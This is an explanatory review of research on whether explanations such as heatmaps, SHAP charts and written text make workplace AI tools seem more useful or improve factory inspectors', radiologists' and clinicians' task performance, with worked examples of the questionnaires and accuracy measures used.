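# Does explainability raise the perceived usefulness of AI tools at work? Evidence from factory and clinical studies

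## What counts as an explanation, a usefulness rating and task performance

Explainable AI is artificial intelligence software that gives some account of what its output is based on. A program that inspects circuit boards, for example, might give a board a quality score of 40 out of 100 and colour in the corner that lowered the score. Without the colouring, the same program would be black-box AI, and the inspector would see only the score. Engineers commonly use such explanations to check their models during development. Vendors and researchers have also shown them to workers such as factory inspectors, production planners, radiologists and intensive care doctors, hoping they would find the tools more useful. Studies can test whether they do, and whether workers' opinions of a tool match how well they perform with it.

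The answers matter to anyone buying or designing a workplace AI tool. An explanation takes development effort and screen space, and staff have to learn to read it. Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, observe that adopting new technology always costs a company something, which makes usefulness and actual use critical measures. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, point out that the European Union's AI Act sets stricter transparency and oversight requirements for high-risk systems, which include many clinical tools.

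The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from June 2026, counted 53 studies in which explainability or the communication of uncertainty was a prominent design feature, and found both good and bad effects. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which explanations seemed to do more harm than good in some situations. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who worked with sonographers, write that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions is poorly understood. The findings probably differ partly because researchers have measured different things under the same name.

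### Kinds of explanation

A heatmap is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. For instance, an inspector looking at a circuit board sees a red patch where a component may be missing. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps with Siemens factory workers and US radiologists. The AI's score was the same with and without the heatmap, so the heatmap added no predictive power. It showed people where to look, and someone who knows circuit boards can check that spot against their own knowledge.

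SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) suits predictions made from a table of numbers. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, treating the input factors as the players. Each factor receives a positive or negative contribution, and the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Suppose a heart-failure warning tool puts the average patient's risk of deterioration at 20% and one patient's at 45%. A SHAP list might attribute 18 points to a kidney value, 12 to a marker of heart strain and minus 5 to a normal sodium level, which add up to the 25-point difference. Haas and colleagues showed a display of this kind, built on seven clinical parameters, to cardiovascular professionals in Germany. In production planning, Heider and colleagues describe using SHAP to show which features of a proposed schedule matter most to its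 score. They apply it to a simpler model that imitates the planning software, so the planner sees an explanation of the simpler model, not of the software itself.

A SHAP list describes a model and may provide little information about the patient. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* warns that its SHAP rankings are specific to the model and do not establish a stable biological ranking.

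Past cases are a third form of explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a fictitious AI that recommended drug and fluid doses. In one panel, a doctor choosing a fluid dose for a patient with sepsis could see the three past cases that most influenced the recommendation. Another panel gave a written explanation, a sentence or two long, of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives.

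An explanation's format can affect how people rate it. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a system in which a language model turns SHAP factors into a written report for cardiologists, giving them the same content as prose instead of a chart. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another method, Occlusion-1, among members of the public and medical students. People reported better understanding of Occlusion-1 and more trust in it, but when the researchers separated format from content, this advantage held only where Occlusion-1 was presented as text and SHAP as a chart. A poor rating for SHAP may therefore reflect the use of a bar chart rather than the content of the explanation.

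### Questionnaires

Most studies of usefulness at work go back to Fred Davis, a researcher in information systems. In *Perceived usefulness, perceived ease of use, and user acceptance of information technology*, Davis (1989) thought there were too few valid scales for predicting whether people would accept computers. He built two scales, tested them in two studies with 152 users and four application programs, and trimmed them to six items each. *Technology Acceptance Model*, a reference entry on the model that grew out of this work, gives his definitions. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use is how far they believe using it would be free of effort.

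Senoner and colleagues gave participants all twelve items after the task. The usefulness items cover speed, job performance, productivity, effectiveness, whether the tool would make the job easier, and overall usefulness. The speed item, paraphrased, is that using this AI system in my job would let me finish tasks faster. The ease-of-use items cover learning the system, getting it to do what one wants, clarity, flexibility, becoming skilful with it, and overall ease. None of the twelve mentions an explanation. The word "would" also matters, because participants have inspected images with the tool for at most 35 minutes and are predicting how it would fit into their own jobs.

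On most of these items, 1 means "very unlikely" and 7 "extremely likely". A 6 therefore means that someone thinks the tool would quite likely speed up their work, but it doesn't measure the time saved. The step from 5 to 6 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4, and two people who tick 5 may not hold the belief equally strongly. Researchers average the answers anyway, which works tolerably well for comparing groups that answered the same items under the same conditions, but less well across studies. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), a survey about Microsoft 365 Copilot, used five items for usefulness and two for ease of use, with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

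Many studies also measure workload. The Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s, does this with ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The original version weights the six ratings, but researchers now more often use the raw ratings, according to *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, a study of nurses using infusion pumps. The performance item is easy to misread. It measures perceived performance, because people rate how successful they think they were, and its direction varies between studies. A high number means poor performance in the nurse study but good performance in the questionnaire of Senoner and colleagues.

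Most trust questionnaires descend from a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) describes five of its items as negative (the system is deceptive) and seven as positive (I am confident in the system), each rated from 1 to 7. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) distinguishes the perceived trust that such checklists capture from demonstrated trust, which shows in behaviour. Senoner and colleagues used both concepts. They included six trust items and also preregistered a hypothesis about "trust" as the rate at which people did not overrule correct AI decisions.

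The System Usability Scale is more general and not specific to AI. It has ten statements, five positive and five negative, each answered from 1 to 5. Hyzy, Bond and colleagues (2022) explain the scoring in *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps*. Each odd-numbered (positive) statement scores its answer minus 1, and each even-numbered (negative) statement scores 5 minus its answer. The sum is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. If a nurse answers 4 to every positive statement and 2 to every negative one, each statement scores 3, for a sum of 30 and a final score of 75. The usual benchmark is a mean of 68 with a standard deviation of 12.5, so 75 is about half a standard deviation above the mean.

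### Measuring the work

Task performance is how well people did the work, judged against known correct answers. The Siemens task had 200 product images, 28 of them showing defective products. Imagine an inspector with these results:

| | Inspector rejects | Inspector approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective products | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Sound products | 9 | 163 | 172 |

The detection rate is the share of defective products that the inspector caught, here 21 of 28, or 75%. Ordinary accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, 184 of 200, or 92%. That sounds better than it is, because an inspector who approved everything without looking would still score 86%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the success rate on defective products with the success rate on sound ones:

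balanced accuracy = ½ × (21/28 + 163/172) = ½ × (75.0% + 94.8%) = 84.9%

Approving everything now scores 50%, the same as guessing. Rejecting everything also scores 50%, even though its detection rate is 100%, so the detection rate should not be used alone. Precision, another measure in the same study, is the share of rejected products that were defective. For this inspector, it is 21 of 30, or 70%.

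Some tasks have no single right answer to count. Nagendran and colleagues had doctors choose a dose before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, and calculated what researchers on advice call the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it outright. A doctor who first orders 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, sees the AI recommend 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

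*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* caps the weight of advice at 1 and uses absolute differences, so a doctor who moved from 100 to 50, directly away from the advice, would also score 0.5. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* relays a warning that a middling mean may come from people who mix strategies instead of compromising each time. A high weight of advice is good only when the advice is good. The formula cannot distinguish sensible deference from overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong.

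### Three questions that studies often merge

To find out whether people rate a tool as more useful when it comes with an explanation, researchers must ask users of explainable AI and users of black-box AI the same questions about the tool. The Davis items suit this comparison because they are about the tool as a whole.

Some studies measure whether people find the explanation itself useful, which is much easier to study and needs no black-box comparison. Nagendran and colleagues had doctors score the explanations from 0 to 4. In the cardiology study of written SHAP reports, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that the report increased their trust. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reworded a trust questionnaire meant for automated systems so that participants judged whether "this explanation is reliable". Findings like these can help a designer choose between a chart and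 a paragraph, but they don't show whether people would have rated the tool lower without an explanation.

Testing whether explanations help people do the work better requires correct answers to score their work against, as well as a comparison with black-box AI. In the diabetes study mentioned above, five clinicians rated the SHAP explanations, with mean scores between 3.60 and 4.60. The paper cautions against reading these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

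A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another. A heatmap may help an inspector quickly find a missing component without changing their view of the AI's role in their job. A clinician may like a list of factors because it matches what they already believed, and then accept a wrong recommendation more readily. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* found that clinicians mostly liked the explanations they saw and went along with the AI 86% of the time on average, which the paper treats as a possible sign of overreliance.

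Careful wording can at least separate users' ratings of an AI tool from their ratings of its explanation. In *Co-Created Digital Pretherapy Psychoeducation for Outpatients in Specialized Mental Health Care*, patients filled in the System Usability Scale twice, once for the web portal and once for the videos inside it. Studies of explainable AI could do the same.

### Comparing versions of a tool

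Each participant in a between-person design sees one version of the tool. Senoner and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned people to either black-box or explainable AI. Each participant in a within-person design sees several versions and can compare them. Haas and colleagues showed each of 15 professionals three explanations of the same patient's risk: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual (changes in the patient's values that would have altered the prediction) and an "anchor" (a short rule that is enough to determine the prediction).

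Within-person designs need fewer participants, because a person who rates generously does so for every version. However, trying both versions makes the difference conspicuous, and the order can affect the answers. Someone who has only used the tool without heatmaps cannot make that comparison. A within-person study therefore resembles a sales demonstration of two products, while a between-person study resembles the months after the purchase, when staff work with whichever version the firm bought. Within-person studies will probably show a larger gap in ratings.

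Researchers compare gaps across studies with different scales using the standardized difference, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers around their mean). If the explainable group averages 5.5 on a usefulness item, the black-box group averages 5.0 and both have a standard deviation of 1.25, the standardized difference is 0.5/1.25, or 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, 0.4 means that a random member of the explainable group would give a higher rating than a random member of the black-box group about 61% of the time. Within-person studies sometimes divide by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's ratings instead, so their results are not directly comparable.

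Small samples make these effects hard to estimate precisely. With 24 people in each group, roughly the size of the Siemens experiment, the 95% margin of error on a standardized difference is about ±0.57. An observed difference of 0.4 would be compatible with a large benefit or with none.

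## Why explanations are expected to raise usefulness ratings

Davis's Technology Acceptance Model has no place for explanations. In the model, perceived usefulness and ease of use determine whether people intend to use a system, and people then act on that intention. Researchers who expect explanations to matter have had to attach them to the front of the model. The usual reasoning runs:

explanation noticed → tool seems understandable → trust rises → tool seems useful → intention to use it

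For example, a clerk at an insurance company might use an AI tool to check whether signatures are genuine. The tool labels one signature a forgery and colours the loop of a letter red. The clerk compares the loop with the reference signature and concludes that the verdict is based on something an expert would also check. The tool now seems dependable, which would save the clerk a lot of double-checking, so the clerk rates it as useful and would like to keep it.

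Any of these steps can fail. A busy clerk may read only the verdict, or look at the colours and not understand them. If the red patch falls on a smudge from the scanner, the clerk will understand the tool better and trust it less. Drawing on earlier research, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) point out in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* that explanations can reduce trust when they expose a spurious pattern or high uncertainty. If the tool is bad, a lower usefulness rating would mean that the explanation had worked.

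Trust may also not make a tool seem useful, since a clerk who spots forgeries at a glance can trust the tool completely and still not need it. The link between perceived usefulness and intention to use a tool is weak wherever an employer makes the tool compulsory. For this reason, *The effect of transparency and trust on intelligent system acceptance* (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2022) defines intention as willingness to take the system's advice into account, which remains up to the worker.

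Even if explanations make a tool easier to understand, understanding raises trust, and trust raises perceived usefulness, the effect shrinks at each step. For example, if a rise of one standard deviation in one measure raises the next by half a standard deviation, an explanation that made a tool seem one standard deviation more understandable would raise trust by 0.5 standard deviations and perceived usefulness by only 0.25.

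### Acceptance models with explainability added

Wanner and colleagues tested most of this chain in a survey about factory maintenance. They started from the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, a 2003 model that combines Davis's model with several competing ones and uses the term "performance expectancy" for usefulness. They took four of their five usefulness items from Davis. They extended the model with transparency (whether people feel they would understand why the system decided as it did), belief in the system's ability, and readiness to trust it.

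Participants imagined working in a factory that makes door and window handles. Sensors monitor the bearings in its conveyor belts, and an AI dashboard recommends switching off a belt immediately, although the bearings look fine. The researchers recruited 240 people through Prolific, an online panel, and kept the 160 who passed their checks. Of those 160, 59 had no experience in industrial maintenance, although the paper describes its participants as maintenance experts.

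| Link | Standardized coefficient |
|---|---|
| Transparency → belief in ability | 0.610 |
| Belief in ability → trust | 0.645 |
| Trust → usefulness | 0.345 |
| Transparency → usefulness, directly | 0.346 |
| Usefulness → attitude towards AI | 0.480 |
| Usefulness → intention | 0.313 |
| Attitude towards AI → intention | 0.348 |
| Transparency → trust, directly | not significant |
| Trust → intention, directly | not significant |

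Each coefficient shows how many standard deviations the second factor differs by when the first differs by one standard deviation, holding constant the other factors that the model connects to the second. Multiplying the coefficients along the path from transparency through ability and trust to usefulness gives 0.610 × 0.645 × 0.345, or about 0.14. The paper reports a total indirect effect of transparency on usefulness of 0.159. Adding the direct link of 0.346 gives a total of about 0.5, so roughly two thirds of the association does not pass through trust.

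This evidence for the chain is limited because the researchers did not compare dashboards with and without explanations. They used a single design, which ten maintenance experts had rated as the best explained of four. The transparency scores therefore differed because the people differed, and the total of 0.5 does not directly measure what would happen if a firm added an explanation. The direction of the arrows is also partly the researchers' choice. Wanner and colleagues drew one from trust to usefulness, and acknowledge that several earlier studies drew it the other way.

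*AI-TAM* (2022), by Baroni and colleagues, extends Davis's model more directly. It adds trust in AI and the perceived quality of the AI's output, both taken from research on explainable AI, and people's willingness to contribute to the AI's work, for instance by checking its results. Crowdsourced participants tried a prototype app for reporting car accidents to an insurer, in which AI estimated the damage. Trust and perceived quality had strong positive effects on usefulness, ease of use and intention to use the app, and intention was strongly linked to willingness to contribute. But an explanation might or might not produce trust and perceived quality, and people can hold both beliefs about a black box that has worked well so far.

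### The signature-forgery experiment

In *Explanation matters*, Hamm, Klesel and colleagues (2023) gave an explanation to only some participants. Participants saw 20 pairs of signatures, each with a genuine reference signature and a second one that was forged in half of the pairs. The AI gave a verdict on every pair and was right on 16, with errors on two forgeries and two genuine signatures.

The control group saw only the verdict. The treatment group also saw the pixels of the doubtful signature coloured by SHAP, red where they differed from the reference and green where they resembled it. A slider adjusted the sensitivity of the colouring. Participants had no time limit and answered the questionnaire afterwards.

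The researchers first invited staff at a large insurance organization, who passed the invitation on to colleagues and others like themselves. People from the IT department were excluded. The researchers randomly assigned 39 people to the control group and 67 to the treatment group. They then dropped 27 people from the treatment group because they had used the slider fewer than five times during the experiment, which left 40. Of the 79 people analysed, 84% were under 35 and 73% had little or no experience with AI.

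The explanation barely raised the tool's perceived explainability. On a scale from 1 to 7, the treatment group averaged 4.58 and the control group 4.24, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.31). The groups did differ on one item, "The AI dashboard made its reasoning process clear to me", where the treatment group averaged 4.65 and the control group 3.74 (p = 0.03). Hamm and colleagues argued that this item suited explanations of single decisions better than the others did, and used it alone from then on. Their argument is reasonable, but they made it after seeing which item differed between the groups.

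They then analysed the outcomes twice, first by whether people had received the explanation and then by how clear people said the reasoning was. The percentages below are partial eta squared, which here is the share of variation in an outcome that is associated with the predictor.

| Outcome | Received the explanation | Said the reasoning was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 2% | 19% |
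| Perceived ease of use | 0% | 14% |
| Trust | 0% | 13% |
| Number of correct answers | 2% | 0% |
| Time taken | 19% | 0% |

Only the four double-digit figures are statistically significant. People who found the reasoning clear rated the tool as much more useful, but ratings did not differ reliably between people who received the explanation and people who did not. Hamm and colleagues conclude from the right-hand column that explainable AI leads to higher perceived usefulness and ease of use, and they encourage managers to introduce it. However, only the left-hand column compares people with and without an explanation, and it does not support that conclusion. Hamm and colleagues also interpret the difference in time as a saving.

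The experiment does not rule out an effect of explanations on usefulness either. The two groups' usefulness ratings differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a 95% margin of error of around ±0.45, so the true effect could be moderate or zero. The explanation raised the clarity item by about half a standard deviation, and 19% of shared variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, the chain would predict a rise in usefulness of only 0.5 × 0.44, or 0.22 standard deviations. A study would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

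The exclusions cause a further problem. Randomization makes two groups alike on average, but removing 40% of one group can undo this. The people who kept using the slider may have been more patient or curious, while the control group still included impatient people. A firm that installs explanations also can't exclude the staff who ignore them. Hamm and colleagues themselves suggest that merely being able to look at an explanation may reassure people, much as open-source software reassures users who never read the code, in which case the 27 excluded people belonged in the analysis.

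### Why two answers on one questionnaire agree

People in the control group received no explanation, yet their answers on whether the reasoning was clear had a standard deviation of 2 points, more than twice the 0.91-point gap between the groups. Most of the variation in perceived explainability therefore came from something other than the explanation, and the correlation with usefulness mainly reflects that variation.

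Some of the link between the two ratings probably comes from the shared method. The same person gives both within a few minutes on the same seven-point scale, and some people choose high numbers whatever the question. The wording can overlap too. One ease-of-use item was about whether interaction with the dashboard was "clear and understandable", which nearly repeats the question of whether its reasoning was clear. Wanner and colleagues checked their survey for this kind of bias by testing whether any factor was too predictable from the others, and found no sign of it. Such a check can catch severe cases, but it cannot show which belief came first.

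General liking is another likely source of the correlation between perceived clarity and usefulness. Of two clerks using the version without colours, one who enjoys the task might rate the tool 6 for both, while one who is bored might rate it 2 for both. Across many such clerks, the two ratings would correlate strongly even though nobody had seen an explanation, and giving the bored clerk one might change neither rating. Hamm and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they analysed both factors together, enjoyment of the dashboard accounted for 11% of the variation in perceived clarity and having the explanation for 9%.

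Causation could also run the other way, with perceived usefulness making a tool's reasoning seem clearer. A clerk who has just avoided a mistake because of the tool has good reason to call it useful, and may then feel that its reasoning was clear all along. In that case, greater accuracy would substantially raise ratings of both usefulness and clarity, while clearer reasoning would do little to raise usefulness ratings.

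### Adding a written explanation to a chart

The experiment by Truss and colleagues gives stronger evidence about the early steps in the chain, understanding and trust. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write explanations of seven charts and images that already explained an AI's output, including SHAP plots and a heatmap of a circuit board from the study by Senoner and colleagues. Every participant saw all seven with and without the text, in random order, and each time rated from 1 to 5 whether they understood how the AI worked and whether they trusted its prediction.

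Truss and colleagues recruited the 128 participants through Prolific in August 2026. Their average age was 32, most had a degree, and 95% used AI at least weekly. They were not doing the jobs the scenarios described. Only 75 passed all the attention and honesty checks, but the results for those 75 were very similar to those for the full sample.

With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both gains were statistically significant and were larger among people who seldom used explainability tools. Understanding rose most for the circuit-board heatmap, by 0.53 points. An earlier run with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o, gave similar results.

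These results concern the effect of adding text to an existing explanation. They do not compare explainable with black-box AI, and the researchers did not measure perceived usefulness. The researchers also instructed the language model to mention relevant accuracy improvements, so the circuit-board text included the claim that heatmaps had made real inspectors more accurate. That gave participants a reason to trust the tool whether or not they understood the heatmap.

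Truss and colleagues used a mediation test to check whether trust rose because understanding did. They estimated that the text raised understanding by 0.351 points, and that trust rose by 0.682 points more for each extra point of increase in a person's understanding. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.239, with a 95% interval from 0.115 to 0.380. The total gain in trust was 0.255, which leaves 0.016 for any other route, an amount indistinguishable from zero.

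The experiment supports the first of these numbers as a causal effect, because the researchers controlled who saw the text and when. The second is a correlation between two changes in the same person's answers. Truss and colleagues note that their test does not establish a causal mechanism, because they did not manipulate understanding separately. This matters because, by a rough calculation from the published figures, about 0.22 of the 0.35-point gain in understanding appears to operate through trust if trust is assumed to come first. They also allow that fluent text may create an illusion of understanding, which a self-rating cannot distinguish from real understanding.

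The researchers also asked people how helpful the explanations were. People who rated them as more helpful gave higher ratings for understanding overall (a correlation of 0.32), but their ratings for understanding did not rise more when the explanatory text appeared (−0.01). Researchers who ran a survey without comparing ratings with and without the text would have found only the first correlation, and might well have attributed it to the explanations.

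### Steps that acceptance models leave out

In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, a review of 107 experimental studies, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) object to using acceptance models for this purpose at all. They argue that such models treat the system as a single unit, often consider only usefulness and ease of use as links between the system and the user's reaction, and typically measure no outcomes beyond satisfaction or intention. A questionnaire about a whole tool may miss the effect of one feature, such as a heatmap, and cannot show whether the colours, the wording or the amount of detail caused it.

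They propose a framework from psychology with four stages. The stimulus is an explanation, including its type and format. It acts on the "organism", or the user's inner state, such as understanding, trust and mental load. The response is what the user then does or intends to do, such as relying on the AI's advice. The consequences are the effects on the work, such as errors caught or time saved. For the insurance clerk, the stimulus would be the red loop, and the inner state would be a belief that the verdict is sound. The response would be accepting the verdict, and the consequence would be that a forged claim is stopped or an honest customer is accused.

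The framework makes it easier to see where an explanation failed. In the signature experiment it failed early. Many people hardly used the slider and the rest found the tool only slightly more explainable, so there was little gain in explainability that could raise perceived usefulness. But dividing the process into more steps does not show that one step causes the next. The user's inner state is by definition unobservable, and when researchers measure it by questionnaire, the correlations between its parts have the same weaknesses as those in acceptance models. Reinhard and colleagues also give little weight to the main advantage of the Davis items, that users of both explainable and black-box AI can answer them.

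## How the factory and radiology experiments were run, and how well people did the task

Senoner and colleagues tested heatmaps on electronics workers judging circuit boards and radiologists judging chest X-rays. Unlike most participants in the studies above, these people were doing their own jobs, or nearly so. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and exclusion rules and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in December 2024.

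### The two set-ups

The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in June and July 2021. Fifty-six people from one shift took part, including production staff, quality engineers and team leaders. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographs of circuit boards. For each of four board types, 43 photographs showed sound boards and 7 showed boards with a missing, wrong or faulty component.

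Workers saw each photograph next to a reference image of a defect-free board, as they usually do at Siemens, along with a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did. A random half of the workers also saw a heatmap.

The factory AI compared each photograph with photographs of sound boards, using a 2004 measure of how alike two images are, and rescaled the result to produce the score. It was not a neural network. The heatmap, a technique from 2018, coloured each part of the board by how much it differed from a sound one, with blue for little difference and yellow, orange or red for a lot.

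The radiology experiment ran online in February and March 2024. US radiologists had 35 minutes to look at 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one lung lesion, and say whether a lesion was visible in each. They could enlarge the X-rays but had no reference image. A recruitment firm paid them the same however well they did.

The radiology AI was DenseNet-121, a neural network design from 2017 that other researchers had trained on 224,316 X-rays. Senoner and colleagues converted its probability of a lesion into a score with the same cutoff of 90. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a technique also from 2017, which works backwards through a network to find the image regions that contributed most to its output. Both AI systems were old by the time of publication and, unlike current models, could not describe their findings in words.

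After exclusions, the factory experiment had 48 workers, of whom 22 saw only the score and 26 also saw the heatmap. In the radiology experiment, 61 radiologists saw only the score and 52 also saw the heatmap. Both groups were experienced. The factory workers had been at work for an average of 13.8 years, and the radiologists had practiced for an average of 13.5.

### Accuracy and speed

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
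|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Factory: defects detected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Factory: seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | – |
| Radiology: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiology: lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Radiology: seconds per image | 10.7 | 10.3 | – |

In the factory, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with the heatmap caught an average of 26 of the 28 defects, and workers without it caught 23. The published averages imply that workers without the heatmap wrongly rejected about eight sound boards each, compared with fewer than one for workers who had it.

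The gain in radiology was 4.7 points (interval 1.1 to 8.3), all of it from fewer false alarms. Radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without the heatmap, but those with it reported a lesion in about 23% of the clear X-rays, compared with about 32% for those without it. Senoner and colleagues suggest that radiologists in both groups were cautious because missing a lesion is worse than wrongly reporting one.

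The heatmap did not slow people down in either experiment. The small differences in decision time in the table could easily be due to chance.

In the factory experiment, a worker who ignored the photographs, rejected every board that scored below 90 and approved the rest would have reached 95.6% (last column of the table). Workers who saw the score and used their own judgment did 7 points worse. Those who also saw the heatmap averaged 0.7 points better than the AI alone, and 19 of the 26 beat it. So the heatmap helped mainly by stopping workers from making the AI's verdicts worse.

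The average radiologist missed fewer than one of the seven lesions, while the AI missed two. However, the radiologists also raised far more false alarms than the AI, which wrongly flagged only 3 of the 43 clear X-rays.

Balanced accuracy also varied significantly less among people with heatmaps in both experiments, as one would expect if heatmaps most helped the people who would otherwise have done worst.

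### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to make people follow the AI more often when it was right and overrule it more often when it was wrong, because they could see whether it had picked out something real or something irrelevant.

The first expectation held in both experiments. Workers followed 98.6% of the AI's correct verdicts with the heatmap and 93.5% without it. Radiologists followed 82.1% with the heatmap and 72.4% without it.

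The second improvement, overruling more of the AI's errors, occurred only in the factory. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the errors, compared with 86.4% for those without. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8%, compared with 57.7% for those without. The paper's discussion nevertheless attributes the gains mainly to both improvements, without separating the two experiments.

These percentages make the two improvements look similar in size, but the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. It erred on only 5 of the 200 circuit boards and 5 of the 50 X-rays. Multiplying the percentages by the number of images gives the average number of mistakes per person (totals may be off by 0.1 because of rounding):

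| | Overruled the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, score only | 12.7 | 0.7 | 13.4 |
| Factory, with heatmap | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Radiology, score only | 12.4 | 2.1 | 14.5 |
| Radiology, with heatmap | 8.1 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

Factory workers with heatmaps made 10.5 fewer mistakes each. Accepting more of the AI's correct verdicts accounted for about 10 of that reduction, and catching more of its errors accounted for only 0.5. Balanced accuracy gives extra weight to missed defects, but catching the AI's errors can still account for at most about 1.2 points of the 7.7-point difference on that measure.

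The radiologists seem to have deferred to the AI more in general when they had the heatmap. They agreed with it 10 percentage points more often when it was right and 7 points more often when it was wrong. Deferring more helps when the AI is right on 45 of 50 images. It would help less with a worse AI, or where following one particular error is very harmful.

The evidence that heatmaps help people catch an AI's mistakes is therefore thin. With heatmaps, people caught more mistakes in the factory and slightly fewer in radiology, where the paper reports no significance test for the difference. Both results rest on five images. The factory difference is statistically significant, but the test accounts only for variation among workers, so it can't show whether people would do as well with five different errors. The factory errors also seem to have been easy to spot, since workers with only the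 score and the reference image overruled 86% of them.

Other research gives more reason for doubt. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and similar overlays and found that when people had to judge the images themselves, any benefit was usually limited to cases where the AI was right. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, which reports five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources staff on choosing job candidates.

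The reference image may explain why the factory and radiology results differ. If the heatmap colours a component that has no defect, a worker can compare it with the same component in the image of a defect-free board and dismiss the alarm within seconds. A radiologist has no equivalent image because healthy chests differ so much. If the heatmap colours a faint shadow, the radiologist still has to decide what the shadow is. Müller cites Fok and Weld's suggestion that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's output, which would fit both results.

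### The repeat with online non-experts

Senoner and colleagues also gave the circuit-board task to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in July 2021. They paid each participant $5 plus a bonus of up to $3 for correctly labelled defects. This experiment had a third group, who saw the photographs and reference images without any AI.

| | No AI | Score only | Score and heatmap |
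|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 142 | 151 | 137 |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |
| Defects detected | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The heatmap added 6.3 points of balanced accuracy (interval 2.8 to 9.7), on top of the 9 points added by the score. It also helped people catch the AI's errors, raising the share they overruled from 65.8% to 79.1%. As in the factory, though, most of the reduction in mistakes came from people following the AI's correct verdicts. Even with the heatmap, the non-experts were still 8 points below the AI alone.

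The non-expert result is useful support for the factory result because its sample is six times as large. The non-experts gained 6.3 points and the Siemens workers 7.7, a difference well within the margin of error. These similar gains raise a question about why heatmaps work. The researchers' theory is that experts compare the explanation with their knowledge of the field, so people without that knowledge should gain much less. Perhaps the reference image supplied all the knowledge the task required, or the heatmap helped mainly by narrowing down where to look.

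The analysis includes 430 of the 861 people who started. The others dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or were excluded for misbehaviour. Losses during the task were similar in the two AI groups, and the gain stayed between 4.8 and 7.2 points under every combination of exclusion rules the researchers tried.

### Weak points in the design

The factory sample is small because the shift had no more people to recruit. The confidence interval, which includes gains as small as 3 points, reflects the small sample but not the particulars of this factory, where staff already knew the boards and were used to checking them against a reference image. The radiology experiment, with more than twice as many people and a very different task, makes it less likely that the factory gain was a fluke.

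Exclusions are a more serious worry, as in the signature experiment. Each factory group started with 28 workers. Five in the score-only group ran out of time, but only one in the heatmap group did. Two more workers were excluded from the analysis, one for approving every board and one for results far below the rest of the group.

When Senoner and colleagues repeated the analysis with everyone included, the gain was 8.1 points in the factory and 4.4 in radiology, so the exclusions did not create the effect. The exclusions may have hidden a difference in speed, because the comparison of decision times leaves out workers who were too slow to finish. There were five such workers in one group and one in the other, which is too few to be sure.

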